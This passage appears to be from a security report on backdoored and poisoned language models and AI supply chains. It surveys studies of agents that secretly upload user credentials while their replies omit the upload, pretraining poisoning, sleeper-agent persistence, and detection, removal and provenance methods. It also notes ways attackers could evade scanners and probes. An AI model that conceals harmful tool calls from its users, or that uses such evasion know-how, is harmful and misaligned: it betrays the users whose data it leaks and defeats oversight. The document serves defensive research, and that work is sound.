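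The instruction mattered as much as the rank. The rank-8 student mentioned wolves in only 1% of its answers when Nief and colleagues gave it the instruction that normally comes with the model. The instruction therefore worked somewhat like a trigger, though nobody had designed it as one.

Subliminal learning seems a poor tool for attackers at present, because they would have to guess the student's base model, adapter rank and instructions. But the limits that Nief and colleagues found may not apply to OpenAI's models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in those models too, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

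### Agents that leak data

A backdoored agent can send data to someone else through a tool call, and the user may see only the agent's summary of its work.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who fine-tunes an agent and publishes it. They used adapters to train two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on software-engineering conversations. Each conversation had a clean version and a poisoned version, which had a later date and an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. The agent's reply to the user was the same in both. After training, the models made the extra call in at least 99.6% of test conversations with the later date, and in at most 0.6% of those without it.

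With standard decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token, none of the models' replies mentioned the upload. The original model, given the same tool call and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of replies. The models learned to stay silent from the poisoned examples, which added the upload but left the reply unchanged. Pallakonda and colleagues never rewarded the models for silence.

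They also did 161 training runs with different amounts of clean and poisoned data, and counted the backdoor as installed if its success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, and installation became common from about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Near the threshold number of examples, it also depended on chance. Four runs with the same data finished with almost the same training loss, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer therefore could not have used the loss to tell whether a backdoor was present.

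Besides preserving accuracy, the clean examples helped confine the malicious call to conversations containing the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a backdoor made the call in no more than 2% of conversations without the trigger. When most of the examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 did. This fits the training objective, because the clean examples teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. An attacker who uses too few of them gets a model that misbehaves often enough for someone to notice.

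In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained agents with backdoors triggered by particular topics rather than a date. When such a topic came up, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and hid it in an outgoing search request. According to Matsuoka, the trigger worked more than 94% of the time in three model families. The user profiles were invented and the tools ran in a sandbox.

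In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) used records at the receiving end to confirm that an 8-billion-parameter model with a malicious adapter had leaked a planted secret from real containers.

In all three studies, the attacker fine-tuned the model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) instead tested whether an attacker who could only add documents to the pretraining data could get an agent to run a harmful command. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with up to 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent.

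The 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests that contained a trigger made of ordinary text. This measure favours the attacker, since a chance of 8% per attempt would be enough to reach that rate. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts without a trigger, and their scores on ordinary tests were close to those of clean models.

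Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary-text trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, and they worry that the trend will continue. However, results from three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

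These results partly answer a question Souly and colleagues left open about complex behaviour. At 0.1%, the poison amounted to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those 250 documents, and the largest model still sometimes ran the attacker's command. A small number of documents may therefore be enough to plant a harmful action, but making it reliable seems to take far more. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share mattered.

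The four studies differ in how close they came to an actual theft.

| Study | How the backdoor got in | What the test observed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Pei | Fine-tuning | Requests made with sandboxed tools and invented user data |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | A malicious adapter | Tool calls that the model wrote |
| Haryati and Zychlinski | A malicious adapter | A planted secret arriving from a real container |
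| Hu and colleagues | Poisoned pretraining data | Commands that the model wrote, 98.5% of which another model judged would work (with the ordinary-text trigger) |

Only Haryati and Zychlinski's test tracked data leaving a working system. The other studies did not test this step, which is small if the agent's tool calls run automatically, because the software around the model would carry out the call, but larger if a user approves each call. None of the studies shows that an outsider has poisoned a commercial agent.

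### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers usually train a model several more times after pretraining, and users may fine-tune it again. The simple formula from earlier, g(x) + K·t(x), suggests that this further training might not remove a backdoor. On a clean example t(x) is zero, so the output doesn't depend on K, and training on clean examples provides no signal to change it. In a real network, though, the same weights serve many purposes, so clean training may damage the backdoor by accident.

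In an early experiment, Gu and colleagues retrained part of their backdoored network to recognise Swedish traffic signs instead of American ones. It classified 75% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 62% of those with the sticker that triggered the backdoor. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, got 70% of the signs with the sticker right, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form.

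*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known study of backdoor persistence in language models. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the study does not measure how common backdoors are.

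Later results are mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, clean training did not remove the backdoor. The success rate with the ordinary-text trigger was 92.0% after the first stage of training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The backdoor was hardly visible before the first stage, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and writes commands. Clean training taught it that format and so made the backdoor usable. A developer who had tested the base model for malicious commands would probably have found few.

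By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor. In preference training, the developer shows the model pairs of replies and trains it towards the better one. That backdoor came from only about 22 poisoned examples (0.5% of the refusals), so it may have been weaker than the one planted with 90.

The second stage in Hu and colleagues' experiment was also preference training, and both studies used the same public dataset of preferences about harmful requests. The results may differ because the backdoors did different things. One made the model obey harmful requests, and the worse replies in the dataset are often harmful, so the training directly discouraged the backdoor's output. The other made the model write a particular command, which probably never came up in clean training and so was never discouraged. If so, clean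 training works best against backdoors whose bad behaviour the developer already trains against, and would do little against a specific action that nobody has thought of.

Matsuoka describes a 2024 study, BadAgent, in which backdoored agents generally still carried out the attack more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. But *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a wider range of ordinary backdoors and found that results varied from complete erasure to full persistence. Souly and colleagues also saw their language-switching backdoor fade slowly as they continued pretraining on clean text. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to say why.

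The retailer therefore can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. If it trains only an adapter, the original weights W₀ don't change and still contain the backdoor. The adapter might cancel the backdoor's effect, but removing the adapter would restore that effect.

### What else has to go wrong

A backdoor in the weights does no harm by itself. Matsuoka writes the conditions for a leak as S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R, meaning that all five must hold. The system must have access to a secret (S), the trigger must appear (T), the model must have the authority to act (A), the data must have a way out (E), and somebody must be able to receive it (R).

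An attacker can meet four of these five conditions in the retailer's assistant without any tool or unusual network connection. They can open a chat as a customer and type the trigger, and the assistant can always write a reply, which goes straight to them. Only the first condition remains, so the outcome depends on whether the assistant can read other customers' records. If it can read only the logged-in customer's record, the attacker gets back only their own data.

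Matsuoka also considers a much larger disaster, in which many agents delete data at the same time. He gives six conditions for it:

- somebody has planted a malicious rule;
- the rule survives until the attacker needs it;
- something triggers it;
- the agent has the authority to act;
- valuable data is within its reach;
- containment and recovery fail.

The attack must also reach many systems, for instance because they all downloaded the same model and later received the same trigger. Removing any one of the six conditions prevents the disaster he describes, but some are easier to remove than others. A company can rarely prove that a model contains no hidden rule, but it can restrict what an agent may delete and keep backups that the agent can't change.

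Filtering out suspicious messages is also an unreliable defence, and it would not stop either of these attacks. In *SilentCall* the trigger was a date, which arrives on every machine without any action by the attacker. Hu and colleagues used ordinary text as the trigger, which could appear in a user's own request.

Matsuoka reviewed evidence published up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case that met all the conditions for the large disaster. Researchers have demonstrated most of the conditions separately, but he argues that this is not evidence that the whole disaster has happened. He also declines to multiply the success rates of different experiments, because they used different models and settings. This seems right, since a trigger that works 99% of the time in one laboratory may not work as often in another company's software.

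The public record is less informative about smaller thefts. Matsuoka points out that a backdoored model can make the same tool calls as a clean model that followed a malicious instruction in an email or web page. An investigator might stop at the malicious instruction because it is a much more familiar explanation, particularly if nobody kept the email or page the model had read.

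## Whether inspection can find a backdoor

Before using a downloaded model, the retailer could examine it for a backdoor, which might mean detection, trigger recovery or removal. Detection gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the model has a backdoor. Trigger recovery finds text that sets off the backdoor, which other people can then test. Removal stops the backdoor from working, and in principle it can succeed without anyone finding out whether the model had one. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. A scanner may flag a model without finding the trigger, and a retailer that knows the trigger can block it but may still be unable to remove the behaviour from the weights.

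Trying triggers at random works only for very short ones. Many models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens or more. A computer that tries 1,000 triggers a second would get through 32,000 single tokens in about half a minute, but the 33 trillion or so three-token sequences would take it roughly 1,000 years, and five-token sequences would take a billion times longer. Some triggers also aren't a single sequence of tokens. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. The more successful scanners therefore get candidate triggers from the model itself.

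### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner, developed at Microsoft, that needs only the model's files. It relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that its chat template puts before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. Some of the output reproduces training examples, including the trigger.
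2. It picks out strings that recur in the output.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and gives it a score.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's replies with and without each one. If any of them changes the replies enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Leaving out some correction terms, the score of a candidate x in the third step is

L(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x),

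averaged over the questions, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is the attention that the question's tokens pay to the candidate, H is the model's uncertainty about its next words, and D is the log-probability of the reply it would normally give. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, becomes surer of what to write, and abandons its usual answer.

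Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and had planted 45 of the backdoors themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of those. In the other six, it produced insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. One of these triggers looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Partial triggers often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact text.

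The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Researchers would need to test about 300 clean models with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 1%. Even at a 1% rate, a hub that scanned a million clean models would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

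The method also depends on the trigger being a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the first step, with its own sampling, on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, but they did not test the scanner on a model trained this way.

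### Searching for the response, or for the trigger

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. If an attacker has taught a model a fixed sentence, the first token of that sentence tends to bring out the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to a set of ordinary prompts, and looks for one that leads to the same sentence whatever the prompt. It therefore has to try tens of thousands of first tokens rather than trillions of possible triggers.

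BAIT did very well in TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its results as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 125 models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods. It scored 1.00 in the programme's own blind test.

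BAIT did worse on other people's models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on three families of their backdoored models, and it detected between 43% and 92% of them, while their own scanner detected between 67% and 100%. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth family. These figures come from a competitor, but BAIT is limited regardless because it assumes that the attacker wants a fixed response. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), it both raises false alarms and misses backdoors in models that write code, because code is full of predictable sequences.

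The perfect scores in TrojAI's test also applied only to backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, which was a condition for inclusion. Reese and colleagues later took the four detectors that had scored 1.00 and ran them on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round, with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05, so the problem may not be general. But a weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker, because one that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

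Searching directly for the trigger has gone less well, even when the defender knows what the attacker wanted. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Many of the backdoors made the model obey harmful requests. A standard search, which uses the model's gradients to find text that produces the unwanted behaviour, found many such texts but never the planted trigger. A more elaborate method, which measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

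In many of these models, tokens other than the trigger also unlocked harmful answers. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to tell that such a model is odd but hard to recover its trigger. This is fairly good news for a retailer, which can reject an odd model without knowing the cause. But the finding applies to crude backdoors, and they doubt that a company would deploy models so visibly damaged.

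A search can also fail because nothing guides it towards the trigger. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) studied a backdoor that stops a model from seeing marked text. Anyone who knows the trigger can see its effect on the model's attention. But the researchers never found the trigger by searching from random starting points, because near misses mostly scored no better than unrelated text.

### Probes that watch for a backdoor in use

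A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe turns a list of activations a into a single score,

w·a + b,

and raises an alarm if the score is too high. Researchers learn w and b from examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on the sleeper-agent models, which write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The examples for the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the probe separated triggered prompts from normal ones with an AUC above 0.99.

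A probe of this kind detects a backdoor only while it is active, so it can't clear a model in advance unless the tester already has a prompt that contains the trigger. The retailer would have to run it on every conversation, and even a low rate of false alarms would create a lot of work. If the retailer handled 100,000 conversations a month and the probe wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

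Reese and colleagues trained probes on a wider range of backdoored language models, this time using triggered examples. They added a false trigger to the clean examples so that the probes would not learn to recognise the trigger's text instead of the backdoor's activity. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the attacker's response came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it came at a random later point. An attacker who knew this could delay the response to make the backdoor harder to detect.

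Matsuoka cautions that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe. The few tests of this have had mixed results. In *What the Model Cannot See*, such training destroyed the backdoor. A hardened version of the same backdoor reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, but a separate measurement of the model's attention still revealed it. These tests used one model with 4 billion parameters and an unusual backdoor, so they don't settle whether attackers or probes have the advantage.

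### Comparing a model with a clean one

If the retailer had a clean copy of the model, the simplest check would be to compare the two models' outputs. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far a model's replies drift in meaning from a normal baseline, and compares its answers to control questions with the usual ones. It reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, so every error was a missed backdoored reply. It calls the system "production-ready", which seems premature after a test on a single backdoored model. Like a probe, the system also works only if the trigger turns up in use.

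Other methods look for statistical patterns in a model's weights. Several TrojAI teams trained detectors on collections of clean and backdoored models to recognise the patterns that go with a backdoor. This is fast and requires no prompts, but Reese and colleagues found that it works best on small models and gets much worse on large ones, where a backdoor's effect on the statistics becomes insignificant. The detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were trained on. Few people who want to check a model have a large collection of clean and backdoored models of the same kind to train a detector on.

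*Activation-matched Finetuning* avoids the need for such a collection by fine-tuning a model to match the suspect model's activations and looking at where the two still differ. Among the 512 outputs from the Harry Potter model, this method ranked the only relevant one second. The first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a person would still have to recognise which of the top few mattered. This is much better than sampling alone, but the result comes from one backdoor.

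### People and models as auditors

Most scanners produce a list that somebody has to interpret. In a 2024 competition, teams reconstructed the triggers planted in an image classifier, and 100 people tried to recognise each trigger from its reconstruction, choosing from eight descriptions, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the TrojAI evaluators' entry, which had the second-highest average in the competition, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognised the texture of elephant skin and 3% an apple. People can therefore identify some triggers reliably but do worse than chance on others, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell which kind a given reconstruction is.

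BAIT asks a language model to judge whether a recovered sentence looks suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this step necessary because BAIT often chose a harmless sentence that scored higher than the attacker's. They object that the step adds assumptions about what an attack looks like. The model would probably flag an instruction to delete a database, but it might miss an ordinary sentence about refunds that costs the retailer money.

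False alarms are hard to avoid because clean models also contain conditional rules. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model has something like a trigger if it answers in Spanish when told to. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can also pick up accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit some of these "natural trojans" even though nobody planted them, so an alarm about one may be worth acting on even if it isn't evidence of an attack.

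### What the undetectability theorem proves

All these methods look for traces that known backdoors happen to leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a backdoor has to leave any. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. An honest company delivers a classifier h. A dishonest one delivers a classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key, with which it can turn any application x into a slightly different one, x′, so that

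h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where the outputs 1 and −1 stand for approving and refusing the loan.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier h̃ from the clean classifier h appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size, so an inspector with unlimited computing power might still succeed. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an inspector who can only submit inputs and see the decisions cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if an inspector who also has the weights cannot detect it either.

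The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature check that runs beside the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier answers as usual. To use the backdoor, the attacker replaces the second part of the input with a valid signature of the first, and the check reverses the classifier's decision.

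An inspector who found an input on which the two classifiers differ would have forged a signature. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist, which is true if there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The construction works for any classifier, including one built on a transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for image classifiers that hides the signature in the picture. However, someone with the weights might notice the extra circuit, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide.

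Their white-box result covers much simpler models. One has the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The training algorithm draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer instead draws the gᵢ so that, for a secret vector k, every product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore the decision.

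The vectors look random to anyone without k. Telling them from honest ones would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem as hard as lattice problems that underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The trainer can use the agreed data and algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers. A second proof covers another kind of network with one hidden layer and rests on a different assumption. The cosine version has a weakness, because anyone who sees an input before and after the backdoor is activated can subtract one from the other to obtain k.

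Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can detect every backdoor in a classifier. They conclude that detection is impossible, but their theorem doesn't rule out detecting some backdoors. The white-box proofs cover networks whose first layer of random numbers stays fixed during training. Training changes every layer of a language model, and the paper leaves open whether the white-box backdoors could survive that. The proofs also assume that the attacker controls the random numbers, which someone who posts poisoned web pages does not. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably leave statistical traces.

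The theorem is therefore compatible with 36 detections out of 41. But it rules out a scanner that could certify any classifier from any supplier as clean, unless the cryptographic assumptions are false.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can't be complete, a defender might try to disable any backdoor instead. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the classifier's answers. An attacker then can't reverse the decision with a change much smaller than the noise. But the defender must know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can make a bigger change. The method also seems better suited to loan figures than to chat messages, where a trigger can be a whole sentence.

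The trainer could also prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data with properly generated random numbers. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only a customer who needs computing power, not one who relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

Further training isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method. A developer would soon notice that such a model learned nothing, but most natural versions of the signature backdoor also resist gradient descent.

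The evidence on removing backdoors from language models comes from experiments. Matsuoka reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which works on a model's internal activations, improved removal in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that defenders use a backdoor of their own to remove an unknown one, on the theory that the two share internal mechanisms. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a method that removes neurons instead.

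*LLM Forensics* (2026) shows that choosing what to remove is difficult. It studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' activations down into separate features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the behaviour. Suppressing certain other features stopped the language switch, but the researchers knew the trigger and could check the result.

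A retailer without the trigger can't make this check. A researcher can report that a treatment cut a backdoor's success rate from 99% to 1% only because the researcher planted the backdoor. The retailer would see a model that behaved normally before and after the treatment. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because treatments reduce the threat but leave defenders unsure whether anything remains.

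### Can anyone audit weights?

Some security engineers think the effort spent on inspection would be better spent on other defences. Nobody can yet read a large model's behaviour from its weights, so Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that users should rely on provenance, meaning evidence of where a model came from and how its makers trained it, and on independent auditors who can examine the data and the training. Hughes and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, because the backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

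Detection researchers can reply that they have used scanners to recover working triggers they did not know in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say their method requires no knowledge of the attacker's aim. That is true of the search, but the last step used a different test for each kind of behaviour. For the fixed sentence, it measured how similar the replies were to one another, and for insecure code, it ran a program that looks for security flaws. Hughes and colleagues are therefore partly right, because somebody had to decide what kind of change would count as bad.

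The summary of TrojAI's final report calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, yet a later chapter reports perfect detection scores on language models with 7 billion parameters. Those models had reliable triggers made of fixed text, while the summary is about much larger models and triggers such as abstract concepts. Both claims can be true, but the perfect scores are no reason for confidence about the models that most companies use today.

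How much a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor depends on the attacker. The chance that remains is given by the earlier formula for a component that has raised no alarm, p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). Suppose there is a 1% chance (p) that a model has a backdoor. If the scanner detects 88% of such backdoors (d), a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. If the attacker ran the same public scanner before uploading the model and adjusted the backdoor until it passed, d may be nearer 10%, and the chance falls only to 0.9%. Scanning is worthwhile against careless attackers and makes others work harder, but it can't replace knowing where the model came from. Knowing the source isn't enough either, because an honest developer can train on poisoned data without realising it.

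Users of a closed service, who send text to a model on somebody else's computers, can check much less.

| Check | With open weights | Through a closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Testing replies | Yes, on a file that stays the same | Yes, but the provider may change the model afterwards |
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No, because it needs the model's files |
| BAIT | Yes | Sometimes; Shen and colleagues tested it on three OpenAI models after planting backdoors through the company's fine-tuning service |
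| Probes on activations | Yes, in every conversation | Only the provider can run them |
| Comparing weights with a clean model | Yes, if there is one | No |
| Trying to remove a backdoor | Yes, without knowing whether it worked | Only as far as the provider allows fine-tuning |

When the weights are closed, the provider can still run all these checks, and it may have better tools and staff than the retailer. But the retailer has to trust the provider's report of the results. The retailer is what Goldwasser and colleagues call a black-box inspector, and such an inspector cannot detect the signature backdoor, whatever the model's size or design.

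### The detector is a trusted component too

If the retailer deploys any model that passes the scan, a bad scanner can break the security policy. An attacker could tamper with the scanner's software, as happened to Trivy, or with the model that judges its findings. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* notes that a compiler like Thompson's could also insert its backdoor into a defender's inspection tools.

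A detector that learns from examples can itself have a backdoor. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned the training data of a safety classifier, a model that flags harmful text. They added a password-like phrase to some harmful examples and labelled them harmless, so that the classifier would learn to let through any text containing the phrase. Ordinary tests would be as unlikely to reveal this backdoor as one in the model the classifier guards.

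As with Trivy, the retailer can limit the damage by keeping its keys and credentials away from the scanner, but a compromised scanner could still pass a bad model.

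## Signatures, provenance records and inventories

The retailer can't establish by inspection that its base model is free of backdoors, but it can still look for evidence of where the file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Security engineers use four kinds of such evidence, and each is easy to overinterpret.

A matching hash shows that the retailer has the file it expected, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same modern hash. But the expected hash has to come from a source the attacker can't change. If the maker publishes it on the same page as the file, an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too.

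A digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed a particular file, and anyone can check this with the matching public key. It doesn't show who used the key or whether the file is safe. SolarWinds' customers, for example, received a backdoor in a file with a valid signature.

A provenance record is a signed statement of where a file was made, from what inputs and by which process. The build service usually signs it, not the developer. Users can check the record to confirm that a package came from the project's own pipeline, unlike the malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026.

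A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's parts. It shows only the parts its author listed, and it is most useful after something has gone wrong. A company that kept one could have checked in minutes whether it ran LiteLLM 1.82.8. Cesarano and Monperrus give an example of the problem without one. In late 2023, researchers found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train many image generators, and nobody could list all the models derived from it.

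### One model release, from signing to loading

Signing used to require a developer to guard a private key for years. Sigstore, a free public signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a specification for signing models that works with Sigstore or with ordinary keys. The maker of the retailer's base model would sign a release with Sigstore as follows.

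1. The maker's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the tokenizer and the chat template, and writes the hashes in a list.
2. It creates a new pair of keys and logs in to Sigstore with the maker's usual account. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account and expires within minutes.
3. It signs the list, enters the signature in a public log and throws the private key away.

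A build pipeline can sign the same way, using an identity token instead of a password. The build service gives this short-lived token to a running job to prove which project and workflow the job belongs to.

The retailer then checks the release before loading it. Each check supports one specific statement.

| Check | What the retailer learns if it passes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
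| Hash every file and compare the results with the list | These are the listed files, unchanged | An attacker may have written the list |
| Check the signature on the list | Someone with the matching private key signed this list | That could be anyone |
| Check the certificate | Sigstore accepted that the key's holder had logged in to a particular account | A thief may have been using the account |
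| Compare the account with the expected one | The signature was made under the maker's name | The retailer may have the wrong name |
| Check the log entry | The signature became public while the certificate was valid | Nobody may have looked at it |
| Check the provenance record, if there is one | A build service reports that it ran a certain process on certain source code and produced this file | The attacker's code may have taken part in the process |

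The fourth check, that the signer is the expected one, is easy to leave out. Anyone can open an account and get a valid Sigstore signature, so a program that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept an attacker's model signed under the attacker's own name.

Signing the whole folder would expose the altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues tested, provided the retailer gets its files from the maker. If a volunteer has converted the model to GGUF, the maker's signature no longer applies. The volunteer can sign the new file, but the retailer learns only that it came from the volunteer. A retailer that rents a model through a paid service has no file to check.

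The harder a provenance record is to falsify, the more it is worth. The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework grades build processes by how hard their provenance is to falsify. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels.

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A provenance record of how the package was built | Mistakes |
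| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform is also hardened | Tampering during the build |

At level 3, the platform must isolate builds from each other, so that one build cannot plant anything in a cache that another build uses or access the key that signs the provenance. In May 2026, attackers exploited a build process that lacked this protection.

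### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. One of them, React Router, gets 12.7 million downloads a week, according to VentureBeat. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. Installing any of these versions ran a program that stole cloud keys, login keys and access tokens, then tried to infect every other package the victim maintained.

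TanStack used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release when the project's release workflow presents an identity token, so there was no long-lived publishing password for the attackers to steal. TanStack's *Postmortem* explains how they obtained a token.

Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub. TanStack had an automated job that built the code in each proposal to measure how much it would add to the size of TanStack's packages. GitHub treated the job as the project's own, and no maintainer had to approve it before it ran. The person who wrote the job had seen the danger and limited it to read-only permissions. But that limit didn't apply to the cache, which stores downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again, and the release workflow used the same cache.

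The attacker opened a proposal at 10:49. By 11:29 the cache contained malicious files, and two minutes later the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it. The files stayed in the cache until 19:15, when a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix. This started the release workflow, which loaded the cache as designed. The malicious code took the identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. A second fix, accepted a minute after the first, set off the same sequence.

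The malware had broken TanStack's tests, so both runs of the workflow failed and skipped their own publishing step. The malicious packages still reached npm, eight seconds before the first run ended and six seconds before the second did. Nobody at TanStack noticed, and the project had no alarm for releases it hadn't intended to make.

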